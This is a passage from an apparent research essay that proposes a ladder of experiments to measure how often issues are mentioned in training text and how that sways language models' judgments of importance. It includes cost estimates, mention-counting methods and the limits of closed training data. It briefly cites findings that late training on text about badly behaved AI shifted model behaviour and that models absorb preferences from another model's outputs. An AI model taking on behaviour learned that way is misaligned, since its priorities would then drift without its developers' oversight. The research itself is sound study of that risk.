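When Liu and colleagues tested their models with reasoning, the exaggeration largely disappeared. The models sided with each group about as often as its answers appeared in the training set, so a group with more answers still had more influence. On questions about numerical facts, by contrast, reasoning made the effect of popularity negligible in two of three Qwen models, probably because a correct figure can settle such a question.

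Judging importance involves both fact and opinion, so neither result transfers directly. If reasoning mainly helps the model recall and compare death tolls, *b* should shrink and *c* should grow. If *b* stays the same when the model writes down both tolls correctly, mentions also affect answers the model has reasoned about. *b* could become negative if the model reasons that a much-covered disease is less neglected.

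The researcher can distinguish these explanations by asking about every pair with no reasoning, with a short reasoning limit and with a long one, then repeating the questions with deaths as the stated criterion. If *b* is negative only when the question doesn't state a criterion, the model is probably taking into account how neglected each issue is.

### A ladder of tests

These comparisons can progress from small controlled models to the systems people use. Each step reduces control over the training text but makes the test more realistic.

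1. Repeat the experiment at three or more model sizes, with the number of disease documents fixed in one series and their share fixed in another.
2. Apply at least two kinds of post-training to every model, and estimate *b* and *c* after each stage.
3. Ask the final models the same questions with and without reasoning.
4. Use the results to predict how an open model with a searchable corpus will rank real diseases, and publish the predictions before testing it.
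5. Test current closed models on real issues that match in size but differ greatly in coverage.

The cost rises steeply in the first step. A small run like those of Chan and colleagues takes about 8 processor-hours. *Hubble* (2025), which studies memorisation by adding chosen passages to pretraining text, reports that training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 processor-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At the $1.75 per processor-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, those two runs would cost about $2,000 and $13,300. Training the larger model on all sixteen arrangements of the disease names would cost about $213,000, and training it on four would cost about $53,000.

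Sharing a training run with other experiments would cost less. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes several experiments run during the training of a single 1-billion-parameter model. One of them taught the model the content of four fictional texts by adding paraphrases, which made up 26 million tokens, or 0.012 per cent of the training data. The whole disease corpus is about the same size. But only about 50,000 tokens per disease are in documents that state the toll, so the success with four texts doesn't guarantee that a model would learn sixteen tolls. Another experiment's documents might also affect the model's answers about diseases.

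For the fourth step, the researcher needs mention counts for real diseases. Merullo and colleagues have released a program that counts names in the exact sequences a model trained on. It searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 names in about a day on 900 processors. The researcher would use these counts, published death estimates, and the values of *b* and *c* from the earlier steps to predict the model's choice for each pair of diseases.

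The prediction has to do better than one based on deaths alone. The best pairs of diseases for testing this have similar death tolls and very different coverage. Testing several late checkpoints would also help, because a disease's position at the final one could be partly accidental. *LMEnt* (2025), a project that links a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge to its pretraining data, found that the model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training and learned the most in the last 20,000 steps.

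If the prediction fails, the researcher should find out why before testing closed models. The invented diseases might have lacked something that affects judgments of real ones, such as stories about patients. The researcher could then test the revised prediction on a second open model.

In the last step, even a real effect may be hard to detect. Suppose the earlier steps predict a *b* of 0.2 after post-training and reasoning. For two diseases with equal deaths and a hundredfold difference in coverage, the model should choose the much-covered one 60 per cent of the time. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so this result would be barely distinguishable from an even split. Several hundred pairs would be better, but there may not be enough real diseases with reliable figures and such different coverage. Including disasters, injuries and crimes would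 give more pairs, but they would be harder to match on severity and how preventable they are.

Some companies let outsiders fine-tune their closed models, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4.1 models that Slocum and colleagues used. The researcher can also fine-tune such a model on text about the sixteen invented diseases, and would then again control how often each disease is mentioned and how large it is said to be. This would still test only the effect of late training, which in the experiment on AI behaviour differed from the effect of including the same kind of text throughout training.

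### What undisclosed training data leaves unknown

Some models have secret training text even though anyone can download their weights. Gu and colleagues studied three such families, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. Because they couldn't count mentions in the training text, they used Wikipedia page views instead. They also had to assume that models in the same family had similar training text.

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate mention counts from a model's internal states. They fitted a statistical model to measurements from OLMo, where they knew the true counts, and applied it to GPT-J. For single names, 65 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average. When they fitted it to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figures were 49 and 41 per cent. Estimates of how often two names were mentioned together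 were barely better than guessing the average.

Individual estimates could be far off. The name "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method estimated 5,826 from the sentence about Prince William's mother and 131 from the one about Prince Harry's. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies do not provide for closed models.

Researchers who can't see a company's training data can instead count how often issues are mentioned in several public corpora, and use only pairs whose counts differ at least a hundredfold in every corpus. This assumes that the company's text resembles public text, which may not be true if the company filters it. A list of blocked terms like the one Tice and colleagues used could remove most discussion of an issue without outsiders knowing. A company may also repeat sources it considers good, buy private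 archives or add machine-written text.

Even an exact count of the pretraining text would miss other influences on a model's priorities. Half a billion tokens about badly behaved AI late in training had a larger effect than ten times as many spread throughout, so developers would also have to publish the order of the text. Post-training data can shift preferences again. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on another model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up its preferences, although the tasks included no opinion questions. A closed model trained this way could have acquired a priority that hardly appears in its own training text.

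Errors in the counts also make the effect of mentions look smaller than it is. If the errors in the logarithms of the counts are random and half as large as the real spread between issues, the regression will recover only 80 per cent of *b*. A small estimate for a closed model could therefore mean only that the counts in public corpora are a poor match for those in its training text. Even a large estimate would show only a correlation, since outsiders cannot retrain the model on different text.
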